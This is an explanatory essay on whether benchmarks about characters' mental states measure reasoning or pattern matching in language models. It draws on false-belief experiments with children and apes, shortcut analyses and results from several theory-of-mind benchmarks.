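# Do benchmarks about characters' mental states test reasoning or pattern matching? Perception and cognition questions in AI evaluation

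## What these benchmarks ask and what a score could mean

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and other mental states to others, and use them to explain or predict behaviour. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in a 1978 article in which they asked whether chimpanzees have this ability, and psychologists soon asked the same about children. AI researchers now ask it about language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it, and about multimodal models, which also take images, video or audio. They usually test for it with a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with an answer key. The model gets a story, a film clip or a conversation, and then a question about what somebody in it believes, wants or intends.

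Many benchmarks mix questions about characters' mental states with plainer ones, such as what a character wore or where she stood, and many report that models do better on the plainer ones. This gap does not show that models see well but understand people badly, nor would a high score on the mental-state questions show that they understand people. A model could answer either kind of question by reasoning or by matching a familiar pattern.

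### The false-belief task

Many of these tests descend from an experiment that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983. Children between three and nine watched sketches in which a character put an object somewhere and left, and someone then moved it. The children were asked where he would look for it when he came back. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in the *Theory of Mind* entry of PsychTable, an online catalogue of proposed psychological adaptations, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original place in both sketches they saw. Among four- to six-year-olds 57% did, and among six- to nine-year-olds 86% did. Forgetting explains little of this, because when four- to six-year-olds answered wrongly, they had forgotten the original place in only about a fifth of cases.

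The best-known version is simpler. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, adapted the task to compare autistic children with typically developing children and children with Down's syndrome. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out, Anne moves it to a box, and Sally returns. The experimenter asks the child where Sally will look, where the marble really is, and where it was at the start.

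Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, retell an argument for why the belief has to be false, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others made in reply to Premack and Woodruff. Suppose somebody hungry walks in and believes, correctly, that the chocolate is in the basket. An onlooker who knows where the chocolate is can predict that she will go to the basket without thinking about her mind, so a correct prediction does not show whether the onlooker used her belief or the facts. If the chocolate has been moved without her knowledge, the two predictions differ. A test item in which the character is mistaken like this is a false-belief item, and the matched item in which the character's belief agrees with the facts is a true-belief item.

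Bloom and German thought psychologists relied too heavily on the false-belief task. To pass, a child must also follow two characters through a story, remember both of the object's locations, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she should. Three-year-olds also fail a version that replaces the belief with a photograph, in which someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child has to say what the picture shows. A child may therefore fail the false-belief task for reasons unrelated to understanding minds.

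### One scene, five questions

An invented scene helps distinguish the kinds of question. Nora has had several glasses of wine at dinner and says she will drive to the station later. She puts her car keys in the hall drawer and takes the dog out. While she is out, her brother Daniel moves the keys to a blue jar in the kitchen. Then Nora comes back.

| Kind of question | Example | Expected answer |
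|---|---|---|
| Perception | Where did Daniel put the keys? | In the blue jar |
| Access | Did Nora see him move them? | No |
| Mental state: belief | Where does Nora think her keys are? | In the hall drawer |
| Mental state: motive | Why did Daniel move the keys? | To stop her from driving |
| Application | Where will Nora go first to get her keys? | To the hall drawer |

A perception question asks about something that can be seen, heard or read in the scene. An access question asks what a character saw or heard. A mental-state question asks about a character's belief, intention, desire, emotion or motive; some benchmarks label it "cognition" or "reasoning". An application question involves a mental state only as a step towards another answer, such as what Nora will do next or whether opening the drawer was foolish.

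The two mental-state questions differ in how fully the story determines the answer. Nora's belief follows almost by logic, because she put the keys there, she saw nothing, and nobody told her. Daniel's motive is more open to interpretation; for example, he may want the car himself. The answer key for a motive question records what its writers found most likely, so a score on such questions measures agreement with them.

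Wimmer and Perner's question, where the character will look, is an application question by this scheme. The distinction hardly matters with children. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) point out in *Why Do Young Children Look so Smart* that asking where she will look and asking where she thinks the object is give much the same results. Whether the same is true of models needs to be tested.

### Two meanings of "perception"

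Papers use the word "perception" in two senses, which causes confusion. The sense from computer vision is what the *model* can detect in the scene (the blue jar), and the sense from psychology is what a *character* in the scene observed (Nora, out with the dog, saw nothing).

The psychological sense appears in ATOMS, a widely used list of abilities drawn from studies of young children. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) describes its seven categories: intentions, desires, emotions, knowledge, percepts, beliefs and non-literal communication. "Percepts" there covers taking another person's visual or auditory point of view and linking what people see to what they do. A written story can test all this because it can state who was in the room, and the review lists several text-only benchmarks that do so. Chen, Wu and colleagues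 (2024) built *ToMBench*, also a written test, on the same seven categories, but they dropped percepts because they considered visual cues necessary for it. They still kept "percepts-knowledge links" under "knowledge", and this ability is close to what an access question tests.

The other sense, and its contrast with "cognition", came from work on images. *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018), by Rowan Zellers and colleagues, introduced a dataset of 290,000 multiple-choice questions about 110,000 movie scenes. It distinguished "recognition-level" perception, which detects objects and their attributes, from "cognition-level" reasoning about people's likely intents, goals and social dynamics. In one diner scene, a man points across the table while looking at the server, and the model has to say why. The correct answer is that he is telling her who ordered the pancakes. The model chooses one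 of four answers, then one of four justifications. The chance level, the expected score from random guessing, is therefore 25% for each step and 6.25% for both. People got both right 85% of the time, and the best model did so 44% of the time.

Zellers and colleagues were already worried about shortcuts, which are regularities in a test that yield correct answers without the intended inference. For instance, the right option might tend to have a typical wording. To prevent this, they used every correct answer three more times as a wrong answer to other questions, so that no answer is more likely to be right when read without its question. This method cannot remove cues in how a question and its answer fit together, which later audits of visual datasets looked for.

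The next well-known benchmark to use the contrast, *MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), has no subtask about mental states. It tested thirty multimodal models on fourteen subtasks made of yes-or-no questions. Ten come under perception: the existence, count, position and colour of objects, the recognition of posters, celebrities, scenes, landmarks and artworks, and the reading of printed text. The four under cognition are commonsense reasoning, arithmetic, translation and computer code. A model could therefore top the cognition ranking without showing whether it can tell what Nora thinks. MMBench has a similar split, sorting its 3,217 questions first into perception and reasoning. Both splits are still in use; *Mitigating Mask Prior Drift and Positional Attention Collapse* (2026) describes both among its test sets. A gap between "perception" and "cognition" scores on one benchmark may therefore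 have little to do with a gap between scores of the same names on another.

### Reasoning, pattern matching and new cases

"Reasoning" and "pattern matching" are harder to define, and arguments about which one a model "really" does are rarely settled. A useful way to define them is by what each predicts about cases the model has not met. If a model reasons about Nora's belief, its answers depend on where she put the keys, what she saw and what anyone told her. If she watches Daniel through the kitchen window, the answer should change to the jar. If the blue jar is replaced with a biscuit tin in the original story, the answer should stay the same. If a model matches patterns, its answers depend on some feature that happened to accompany the right answer in earlier examples. It does well while that link holds and errs in a predictable direction when it doesn't. Researchers test for this with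 altered items, in which a small change to the story is known either to change the correct answer or to leave it the same.

The simplest pattern for the keys story is "name the first place mentioned". On a test of 100 false-belief items about moved objects, all told in order, this rule scores 100%, because the character put the object in the first place and missed the move. If half the items are instead matched true-belief items, in which Nora is in the kitchen while Daniel moves the keys, the rule scores 50%, because the right answer to those items is the second place. In general, if a share *t* of the items are true-belief items, the rule scores 1 − *t*.

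With two places to choose from, random guessing also averages 50%, so the total score cannot distinguish the rule from guessing. Scores by item type can, because guessing gets about half of each type right. A stricter score that gives credit only when a model gets both items in a matched pair right also separates them. Guessing then averages 25%, the rule scores 0%, and a model that tracks what Nora saw can still reach 100%.

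Early text tests for neural networks used part of this design. For *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018) generated stories about milk that is moved from a fridge to a pantry. They borrowed two control questions from the Sally-Anne experiment: where the milk was at the beginning (memory) and where it really is (reality). They also asked where Sally will look and where Anne thinks Sally will search. Each question was paired with three kinds of story: true-belief stories, false-belief stories, and stories in which Sally leaves but comes back and learns the truth without Anne's knowing. In their answer key, the first place is correct for six of the twelve combinations, so the crude rule would again get half.

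A model that follows that rule gets the reality question wrong, because the answer is always the second place. But a slightly longer rule, "If the question says 'really', name the second place; otherwise the first", answers the memory, reality and first belief questions correctly in every false-belief story. Control questions rule out guessing or repeating one answer, but true-belief stories are needed to expose the longer rule. A model could still pass both kinds of story by looking for the word "exited", since Sally exits in the false-belief story and stays in the true-belief one. That shortcut fails in the third kind of story, where Sally exits, returns, and knows where the milk is.

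None of the four kinds of network that Nematzadeh and colleagues tested met their standard of more than 95% accuracy throughout. One result bears directly on pattern matching. A network with a simple memory kept failing the question of where Sally will look, with a median accuracy of around 50% in the two kinds of story where somebody has a false belief. The researchers then changed the answer key so that both kinds had the same answer to that question, which made the key partly wrong, and the median rose to nearly 100%. The network could apparently learn one answer for two similar-looking story types but had trouble learning a different answer for each.

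### The four combinations

Questions about minds have no monopoly on either way of answering.

| | A pattern is enough | The answer takes reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Perception question** | "What did Nora put in the drawer?" The story has "her car keys" right beside "in the hall drawer". | "Where are the keys now?", after Daniel has moved them three times and then returned them to the place before last. |
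| **Mental-state question** | "Where does Nora think her keys are?", on a test where the first place is always right. | The same question, on a test where she sometimes leaves, sometimes watches, and sometimes gets a text message from Daniel. |

Nematzadeh and colleagues open with a mild case of a fact question that needs some tracking. Mary goes to the bathroom, John moves to the hallway, Mary travels to the office; where is Mary? Finding her name and returning a nearby word may give the bathroom, which is wrong. (A rule that takes the last place after her name works, and within a few years neural networks had mastered nearly all of the twenty toy tasks from which the example comes.)

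If a model gets 90% on perception questions and 60% on mental-state questions, the second set was harder for it. The gap does not show that the model reasoned about one set and matched patterns on the other. It may have used shortcuts on both sets and found fewer that worked on the second, or reasoned about both and made more mistakes on the second.

### What a score could mean

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the disagreement over whether models "have" theory of mind to two different standards, which are whether a model gives the answers people give and whether it reaches them by the same computation. They compare this to multiplication, where a lookup table can return the right product every time, but nobody would say it had learned to multiply. They also discuss the mirror test, in which an animal with a red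 dot on its forehead sees its reflection and touches its own head. They imagine an engineer who programs a robot to raise an arm to its forehead whenever it detects red. The robot passes the test without recognising itself, but its success is no reason to doubt what the test shows about children.

Hu and colleagues observe that most of the favourable evidence on models uses the first standard and most of the unfavourable evidence concerns the second, so both sides can be right. The second standard is more interesting but harder to apply, because psychologists disagree about what people compute. People may work backwards from actions using a theory of how beliefs and desires cause them, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or read some mental states fairly directly off visible features. The definition of reasoning by new cases falls between the two standards. It is based only on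 answers, but the questions are chosen so that the likely shortcuts would give different answers from reasoning. How much such tests can show is disputed, since a sufficiently elaborate rule about behaviour might pass any given test.

Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it is named after. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats a model's success on human theory-of-mind tests as a question of construct validity. The ToMBench results show why the false-belief task is especially open to this doubt. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, trailed people by about ten percentage points across all eight tasks but beat them on false beliefs. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the many published examples and to the stories' rigid template, in which one person moves something without another knowing. Bloom and German thought success on the task was informative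 even where failure was not. That still seems right for a two-year-old, who has not read published versions of the task as a model may have.

Wrong answers also need careful interpretation, even when a shortcut predicts them. Children from about four to seven often pass false-belief items but fail the matched true-belief items, which look easier. One explanation is that they follow a rule that a character who saw everything will succeed and one who missed something will go wrong. The rule gives the wrong answer in many true-belief stories because the character steps out at some point. On this account, children pass false-belief items without reasoning about beliefs. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür tested this explanation against another, that the true-belief question is so trivial that older children suspect a trick. In seven experiments they varied how the task put the question. When children had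 to find a hidden sticker and nobody asked them anything, all age groups did better than chance on true beliefs. When the experimenter warned that some questions were meant for babies, children passed both kinds of item under some conditions. Having an ignorant person ask the question made no difference, and neither did a story in which the character's belief changed over time. The results favour the second explanation, though they leave open why only some of the changes worked.

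## Whether any question can require an inference about a mind

Control questions and true-belief stories rule out particular shortcuts. Psychologists who study animals have long debated the more general worry that whenever someone predicts behaviour by thinking about a mind, a rule that mentions only behaviour may give the same prediction. If so, no question about Nora's keys, however carefully written, could require a model to infer Nora's beliefs.

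### A behaviour rule for every inference

The argument is easiest to follow in a dispute over chimpanzees and food. Hare, Call and Tomasello put a low-ranking and a high-ranking chimpanzee on opposite sides of a room, hid food between them, and gave the low-ranking one a head start. It went for the food more often when its rival had not watched the hiding. The experimenters took this as evidence that chimpanzees understand the link between seeing and knowing. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, disagreed. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

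1. Nobody observes a mental state directly. A chimpanzee that concludes "she saw the food" must start from something observable, such as the fact that she was in the room and facing it.
2. The chimpanzee must therefore already sort behaviour into categories like "present and facing the food". Povinelli and Vonk call these behavioural abstractions.
3. It can also learn, or inherit, an expectation of what follows each category. Rivals who were present and facing the food tend to go and get it.
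4. The category then predicts the rival's behaviour by itself, with no step about what she saw or knows.
5. Both accounts predict the same choices in the experiment, so the chimpanzee's success favours neither.

Suppose a mind-reader infers a mental state *m* = *g*(*c*) from a cue *c* and uses it to predict a behaviour *b* = *h*(*m*). Then *b* = *h*(*g*(*c*)), so a subject that has learned the combined rule from *c* to *b* will make the same predictions as the mind-reader from the same cues.

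Better controls do not obviously help. In one, a high-ranking chimpanzee watched food being hidden but a different one came out to compete, and the low-ranking animal was bolder. Povinelli and Vonk answered that the low-ranking animal could be following another rule, which is that a rival who was present will probably go after the food and one who was absent probably won't. They also did not accept that mind-reading is the simpler explanation, since it needs the same behavioural abstractions and adds mental states to them. They conceded that mental states could explain some imaginable set of data more simply, but did not think the chimpanzee data were like that. *We Don't Need a Microscope to Explore the Chimpanzee's Mind* (Povinelli and Vonk, 2004) again contrasted the two accounts, and in 2007 Povinelli and Derek Penn extended the objection to research on other animals.

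The objection carries over to written stories. Heyes (2014), in *Animal mindreading*, quotes Perner's rule that if a person watches an object go into one place, does not watch it move to another, and has to get it, she will go to the first place. The rule predicts that Nora will go to the hall drawer. If she watches through the kitchen window as Daniel moves the object, the rule no longer applies, so it avoids the mistake that "name the first place" makes. To answer where Nora *thinks* the object is, a model would only have to add that people are said to think a thing is wherever they would go to get it. A model that followed Perner's rule would at least be tracking what Nora saw, which is much more than matching words.

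Heyes finds the objection too easy to make. She points out that if the problem really were one of logic, no experiment could solve it, yet several of its proponents suggest experiments. She also complains that most behaviour rules rest on common sense alone, so a critic can invent one to fit any result. She wants rival explanations to have some independent support from research on how animals learn. The same demand seems reasonable with AI. A critic who attributes a model's success to a shortcut ought to show that the shortcut works on the test, and preferably that it predicts the model's mistakes.

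### Tests that draw on the subject's own experience

One kind of experiment might escape the objection, because the subject has never seen how others behave around the crucial cue. Heyes (1998) proposed it in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, and other researchers came to call it the goggles test. Povinelli and Vonk describe a version with buckets. A chimpanzee puts a red bucket over her head and can't see, then puts on a blue one and can. Later she can beg for food from either of two people, one wearing each bucket. If she begs from the person in blue, she can't be following a rule about how people in blue buckets behave, because she has never met one. She seems to have used her own experience of seeing to work out what somebody else can see.

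In 2019 Kano, Krupenye and colleagues combined this idea with a false-belief test in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*. They gave 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans about five minutes with a white cloth barrier. The cloth was see-through at close range for 24 of the apes and opaque for the other 23, but the two barriers looked alike from a distance. Later all the apes watched the same video, in which an actor sees an object go into one of two boxes and then hides behind the barrier. A character in an ape costume moves the object to the other box, then takes it away altogether. The actor comes back and reaches between the boxes for six seconds, while an eye tracker records where the watching ape looks. An ape that knows the barrier as opaque should expect the actor to try the box where he last saw the object, while one that knows it as see-through has no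 reason to expect either box.

The researchers scored each ape's preference by subtracting the time it looked at the other box from the time it looked at the original box, then dividing by the sum of the two. A score of 0 means no preference. Apes that had met the opaque barrier favoured the original box, apes that had met the see-through barrier had no clear preference, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.033). However, the evidence is weaker than the number of apes suggests, because seventeen looked at neither box during the six seconds, which left 13 in one group and 17 in the other. The groups also did not differ in which box they looked at first.

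Other results are mixed. Kano and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 18-month-old infants who had worn a real or trick blindfold showed the same pattern as the apes. In *The goggles experiment*, Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015) found that chimpanzees used their own experience when competing for food but not when following an experimenter's gaze. Dogs did not use theirs, according to *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*.

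Some philosophers doubt that even a clear success would settle the matter. Robert Lurz and others suggest that the ape may learn only whether the barrier blocks a straight line between eyes and object. It could then apply a familiar rule, that people search for a thing in the last place to which they had a clear line. Kano and colleagues accept that they cannot exclude this, but they doubt that a simple behaviour rule explains the results, since the two groups saw identical actions and expected different things. Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, offer an intermediate position. A creature might keep track of where somebody last encountered an object, and expect her to act accordingly, without having any concept of belief. That would be enough for many false-belief tasks, but not for those involving mistakes about identity, such as Nora taking the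 keys on the table for Daniel's when they are her own. Two decades after his book on chimpanzees' understanding of the physical world, Povinelli wrote that his old optimism about finding higher-order thinking in animals by experiment "requires considerable dampening".

A language model can't take the goggles test in this form because it has never looked through a bucket, and a story that explains which bucket is see-through already states what the wearer can see.

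### Two conditions for a valid task

Quesque and Rossetti (2020), in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, examined whether the tests that psychologists give to people require them to represent another person's mental state. They concluded that most of the classic tests they examined do not. They set two conditions for a test to meet this requirement. Under *non-merging*, the task must make participants keep the other person's mental state apart from their own. Under *mentalizing*, participants must not be able to succeed through simpler processes alone.

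The question "Where does Nora think her keys are?" meets the non-merging condition in the original story, because the reader knows something that Nora does not. It fails the condition in the true-belief version. The question about Daniel's motive is a doubtful case, because a reader who would also hide the keys of someone who had been drinking can find the expected answer by asking what their own motive would be.

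The mentalizing condition is harder to check. *The impact of state and trait general and social anxiety* reports that Quesque and Rossetti judged false-belief tasks adequate, but they had human participants in mind, not models that may have been trained on many such stories. Whether an item meets the condition therefore depends on whether a person or a model is answering, and on the other items in the test. True-belief items fail the non-merging condition, but a test needs them to detect answers that just follow the rule "name the first place", so the two conditions make more sense for a set of items than for each item.

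*FANToM* (Kim and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark for language models built around both conditions. It uses conversations between several people in which some characters miss part of the talk, so the model has information a character lacks. Some of the wrong answers share many words with the conversation, to catch a model that only matches words. This design blocks word matching, but a model could still use other simple processes, including a rule like Perner's about who was present for what.

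A task can meet both conditions and still measure other things. Saxe, Schulz and Jiang (2006), in *Reading minds versus following rules*, note that anyone who answers a false-belief question must choose between two competing answers and hold back the tempting one, here the jar. They raise the possibility that the task requires only this self-control and no special ability to think about minds.

### Decoding a face and reasoning from a situation

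The tests that do worst on these conditions tend to use faces and movements. In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, participants see a photograph of a person's eyes and choose a word for what the person is thinking or feeling. In Strange Stories, they read about characters who say things they don't literally mean, and explain why the characters say them. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* reports that, on Quesque and Rossetti's analysis, the stories meet both conditions, while the Eyes test only requires recognising and categorising what is in the picture. *Mentalising and depression* observes that a person could recognise a frightened face without any model of what its owner is thinking or why.

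The psychologists Helen Tager-Flusberg and Kate Sullivan had already proposed in 2000 that theory of mind has two components: perceiving mental states from faces, voices and bodies, and working out beliefs and intentions from events. Part of their evidence came from children with Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition. Earlier work had suggested that people with the condition were relatively good at reading faces, but these children did no better than comparison groups on false-belief tasks. In 2004, Mark Sabbagh distinguished "decoding" from "reasoning" and argued that they depend on different brain circuits.

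If these are separate abilities, people who do well on one kind of test need not do well on the other. *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory* reports an average correlation of only 0.089 between Strange Stories and the Eyes test across 27 samples. Unreliable tests would lower the correlation, but probably not that far. In one sample in *Reliability of Theory of Mind Tasks in Schizophrenia, ASD, and Nonclinical Populations*, a revised version of Strange Stories had a reliability of 0.63. Even if the Eyes test's reliability were only 0.5, the two tests should correlate at about √(0.63 × 0.5) ≈ 0.56 if they measured a single ability.

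*Empirical Failures* favours another explanation for the low figure, which is that the tests may not be valid measures of theory of mind. Strange Stories does not correlate reliably with a test based on animated triangles either. Story tests and photograph tests also differ in more than the ability they are meant to measure, since one involves reading a story and explaining it in words and the other involves picking a word for a photograph. Clinical results are hard to compare because studies of the same condition often use different tests. *The impact of state and trait general and social anxiety* discusses a meta-analysis of social anxiety that covered 18 studies and 13 tasks. Two components may also be too few. *Theory of mind: mechanisms, methods, and new directions*, a 2013 review, separates three: the perception of social cues, knowledge of the shared situation, and the interpretation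 of actions.

Still, the distinction helps in interpreting benchmark scores, because it is separate from the one between perception questions and mental-state questions. "How does Nora feel when she finds Daniel holding her keys?" is a mental-state question. If the film shows her scowling, a model can answer by classifying her face, much as it would recognise a jar. If her face is out of shot, the model has to base its answer on what she wants and what he has done.

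Benchmark designers disagree on how to classify such questions. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorts its test items for language models under 15 abilities, including theory of mind, with 156 items, and "social cue recognition", with 127. The latter items come from Social-IQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. They cover, among other things, why somebody did something, how they feel about it and what they will want to do next. Li and colleagues regard them as tests of observation and integration "rather than intention reading", although it is hard to see how one could say why a person acted without reading an intention. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, list poor results on social commonsense tests as evidence against theory of mind in models.

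Some examples in *AwarenessBench* make the categories even harder to distinguish. The one for "pragmatic reasoning" is a question about where a character really thinks the spinach is, which is a question about a belief. In one of the theory of mind examples, a character opens a briefcase labelled "tape", finds a calculator and closes it again. A second character then walks in and sees the briefcase. The question is what *should* be inside. It doesn't mention anyone's belief, and a reader could reasonably go by the label or by the contents. Psychologists have had similar trouble with their terms. *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution* (Quesque, Apperly and colleagues, 2024) is a paper of definitions with 43 authors, including Baron-Cohen and Perner.

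### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

What a model has to do to succeed matters more than the name of the category. Hu and colleagues distinguish giving people's answers from reaching them by people's computation. Suppose people observe an action *A* and infer a mental state *M* by some computation *f*, while a model gets from *A* to an answer *M′* by *f′*. The model matches people's answers if *M* = *M′* on the test items, and matches their computation if *f* = *f′*. Many different functions agree on any finite list of items, which is a more general form of the behaviour-rule objection. Hu and colleagues also identify a third, stronger claim, that the shared computation is a theory of how minds produce actions, which the model runs backwards to infer the mental state from the action. A claim that a model "has" theory of mind may mean any of the three, but a high score directly supports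 only the weakest, that the model gives the same answers as people.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* that even correct answers can be misleading. They distinguish *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what others do, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. Testers assume that a person who can predict a partner's behaviour will act on the prediction. To check whether this holds for language models, the researchers had a model play 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that always made the same move, such as Rock. A win scored 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The researchers also separately prompted the model to predict the opponent's next move.

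The researchers measured play by regret, the average number of points per round that the model lost compared with the best possible play. Against a player who always chooses Rock, the best play is Paper every time, which earns one point a round. Random moves average zero points, so their regret is 1. The researchers also calculated the regret the model would have had if it had always played the best reply to its own prediction.

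| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| Simple non-language learner | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |

Llama-2 70B predicted the opponent almost perfectly but played about as well as if it had chosen moves at random. Mixtral played best of the eight language models and still missed out on more than half a point per round. Riemer and colleagues observe that the "Chat" versions of Llama-2, which were trained further to follow instructions, predicted worse but played better than the plain versions. The drop in prediction is clear, but the gain in play is small enough to be chance, since the confidence intervals overlap at all three model sizes.

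These models are from 2023, so the numbers are no guide to what current models can do, but they do show that correct predictions don't guarantee sensible behaviour. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) makes the same distinction in testing how well a model can brief a team of AI agents. One task checks whether the model knows what each agent needs to be told, and another checks whether the instructions it writes reflect this.

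Like prediction, however, functional success does not require an inference about a mind. The best player in the table predicts by counting the opponent's past moves and picks its own moves by trial and error. It has no concept of an opponent, let alone of an opponent's beliefs. This is not a problem for Riemer and colleagues, because they use "theory of mind" to describe behaviour, whether or not a model explicitly represents anyone's mental state. Anyone who wants to know whether a model has such a representation will need other evidence.

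### What a pattern of answers can add

Povinelli and Vonk's concession about an imaginary set of data is a good place to look for a question that requires an inference about a mind. Heyes discusses Andrew Whiten's proposal to treat a thought like "she knows the food is there" as an intermediate step that connects many cues to many predictions. Suppose Nora could find out about the jar in ten ways, such as seeing Daniel through the window, getting a message from him, or hearing the keys clink against the glass, and that ten questions depend on where she thinks the keys are. A model would need 100 rules to link each cue directly to each answer, but only 20 if it first settled what Nora believes, with ten rules leading from the cues to her belief and ten from her belief to the answers.

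No single item can distinguish the two models, since both can answer all 100 combinations correctly. But if there is an eleventh way for Nora to find out, the first model needs ten more rules, while the second can answer all ten questions as soon as it learns of the new way. When the second model gets Nora's belief wrong, its answers about where she will go and whether she will be surprised should also be wrong in the same direction, whereas the first model's mistakes need not follow any pattern.

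Heyes warns that success with a new cue is weaker evidence than it looks, because the cue may resemble an old one or have occurred alongside it. She also describes a 1990 experiment by Povinelli and colleagues, in which chimpanzees learned to take advice from whichever of two trainers had been in the room when food was hidden. In the follow-up, both trainers were in the room, but one had a bag over his head. Over 30 trials the chimpanzees preferred the trainer who could see, but they chose at random in the first five, so they may have learned a new rule about bags during the test. Language models pose a similar problem over a longer period. Hu and colleagues point out that companies can keep updating a model with new test items, which improves its answers without changing how it computes them. An altered item is therefore most informative the first time a model is tested on anything like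 it.

Failures are also ambiguous. Hu and colleagues caution that items designed to trip up a model may demand more general reasoning ability, so a model may fail them for reasons unrelated to minds. A model whose actions don't match its predictions, like the Rock, Paper, Scissors players, may have no common step between cue and response, or may have one and fail to use it when choosing a move. Measurements inside the model can help distinguish these cases. Consistent answers across many new combinations of cue and question make a common step more likely, but that step could still be a record of where Nora last had a clear view of her keys, without any concept of belief.

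## Text stories: who saw it, what they believe, what they will do

If a model works out what Nora believes before it answers questions about her, its answers should be consistent with each other. Researchers can check this by asking several kinds of question about the same text. Using the same text also makes the scores easier to compare, because when perception questions and mental-state questions come with different stories, one set of stories may be harder to follow.

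The questions build on each other because what a character saw determines what she believes, which largely determines what she will do. Language models have often failed at one of these steps, though not always the same one, and some of their apparent failures come from the question format or the scoring.

### Marking who saw each sentence

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions to Beliefs*, examined the link between seeing and believing. They labeled each sentence in two existing tests with the names of the characters who perceived it. The tests were ToMi, a 2019 set of template stories about moved objects, and *FANToM*, a set of conversations in which some characters miss part of the talk. In one story, Ella and Lucas are in a cellar, where a pair of boots is in a cupboard. Lucas leaves, and Ella moves the boots to a pantry. The sentence about the cupboard gets both names, and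 the sentence about the move gets only Ella's. A program labeled the ToMi stories, and the researchers corrected its output. For the conversations, two of the researchers noted by hand when each character joined and left. They called the labeled versions Percept-ToMi (600 story-question pairs) and Percept-FANToM (220 conversations with 735 sets of questions).

They then took three measurements of eight models from that period, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama-3 70B:

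1. Access: the model reads the text and lists who perceived each sentence. Its score is the share of sentences for which it names exactly the right characters.
2. Belief with the names supplied: the model gets each sentence with the correct names attached, and answers a question such as where Lucas will look for the boots.
3. Belief alone: the model gets the ordinary text and the same question.

(Where Lucas will look is strictly an application question, but ToMi uses it to test belief.)

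The models averaged 0.781 on access in Percept-ToMi and 0.926 in Percept-FANToM, and most of them did about as well in false-belief scenarios as in true-belief ones. Their belief scores were lower and more uneven. On the false-belief items in Percept-ToMi, they averaged 0.50 from the ordinary text and 0.52 with the correct names supplied. In Percept-FANToM, both averages were below 0.02. Jung and colleagues concluded that models are good at inferring what characters perceive but poor at using that to infer what they believe.

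Their own results give some reasons for caution. Supplying the names raised Claude 3 Haiku's score on false-belief items in Percept-ToMi from 0.290 to 0.724. Llama-3 70B's score fell from 0.803 to 0.320, even though the names should have made the question easier. Llama-3 70B can evidently get from the events to the answer, since it answered four out of five of these questions correctly from the plain story, so something about the supplied list must have interfered. The list breaks the story up into the kind of structured format that programs use to exchange data, and the second measurement may partly test how well a model reads that format.

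The access and belief scores on the conversations are also calculated differently. The access score counts each utterance separately, while the belief score counts a set of questions as correct only if the model gets every type of question in it right. The conversations average about 14 turns. A model that marked 92.6% of utterances correctly, with errors scattered at random, would mark a whole conversation correctly only about a third of the time (0.926¹⁴ ≈ 0.34). Real errors probably cluster, which would make the figure higher. But many utterances are easy. In Jung and colleagues' example excerpt, all three characters hear six of the eight utterances, so answering "everyone" each time would score 75%.

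They also checked whether models with better access scores had better belief scores. The correlation was near zero for true-belief items in Percept-ToMi, and elsewhere it was moderate but not statistically significant. Belief scores correlated more clearly with scores on belief questions with the names supplied, which they took as further evidence that the models had trouble inferring belief from perception. Eight models are too few to show this, because a correlation across eight points has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level. On the false-belief items in Percept-ToMi, the published scores give a correlation of 0.52 between access and belief, and a nearly identical 0.58 between belief with and without the names. In Percept-FANToM, all eight models scored between 0 and 0.017 on false-belief items, so there was almost no variation to explain.

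### Deleting what the character missed

A better argument for the paper's conclusion comes from its PercepToM method. The model first lists who perceived what each sentence describes. A simple program then deletes every sentence about something the character in question did not perceive, and the model answers from the remaining text. For Lucas, that text puts the boots in the cupboard and never mentions the pantry.

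Jung and colleagues tried this on five of the eight models, leaving out the three with the weakest access scores. They also tried it with the correct list of names in place of the model's own. These are the scores on false-belief items in Percept-ToMi:

| Model | Story alone | Correct names supplied | Deletion by the model's own list | Deletion by the correct list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.780 | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
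| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 0.863 | 0.915 | 0.993 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.277 | 0.384 | 0.937 | 0.987 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.803 | 0.320 | 0.744 | 0.980 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.597 | 0.607 | 0.964 | 0.970 |

The second and fourth columns of scores draw on the same facts about who perceived what. The main difference is whether the sentence about the pantry is still there. Claude 3 Sonnet gets 38% of the items right with that sentence and 99% without it. It seems that the models had the information they needed about Lucas but could not ignore the pantry when answering. Jung and colleagues describe this as weak inhibitory control, the self-control that Saxe and colleagues thought false-belief tasks might be measuring in people.

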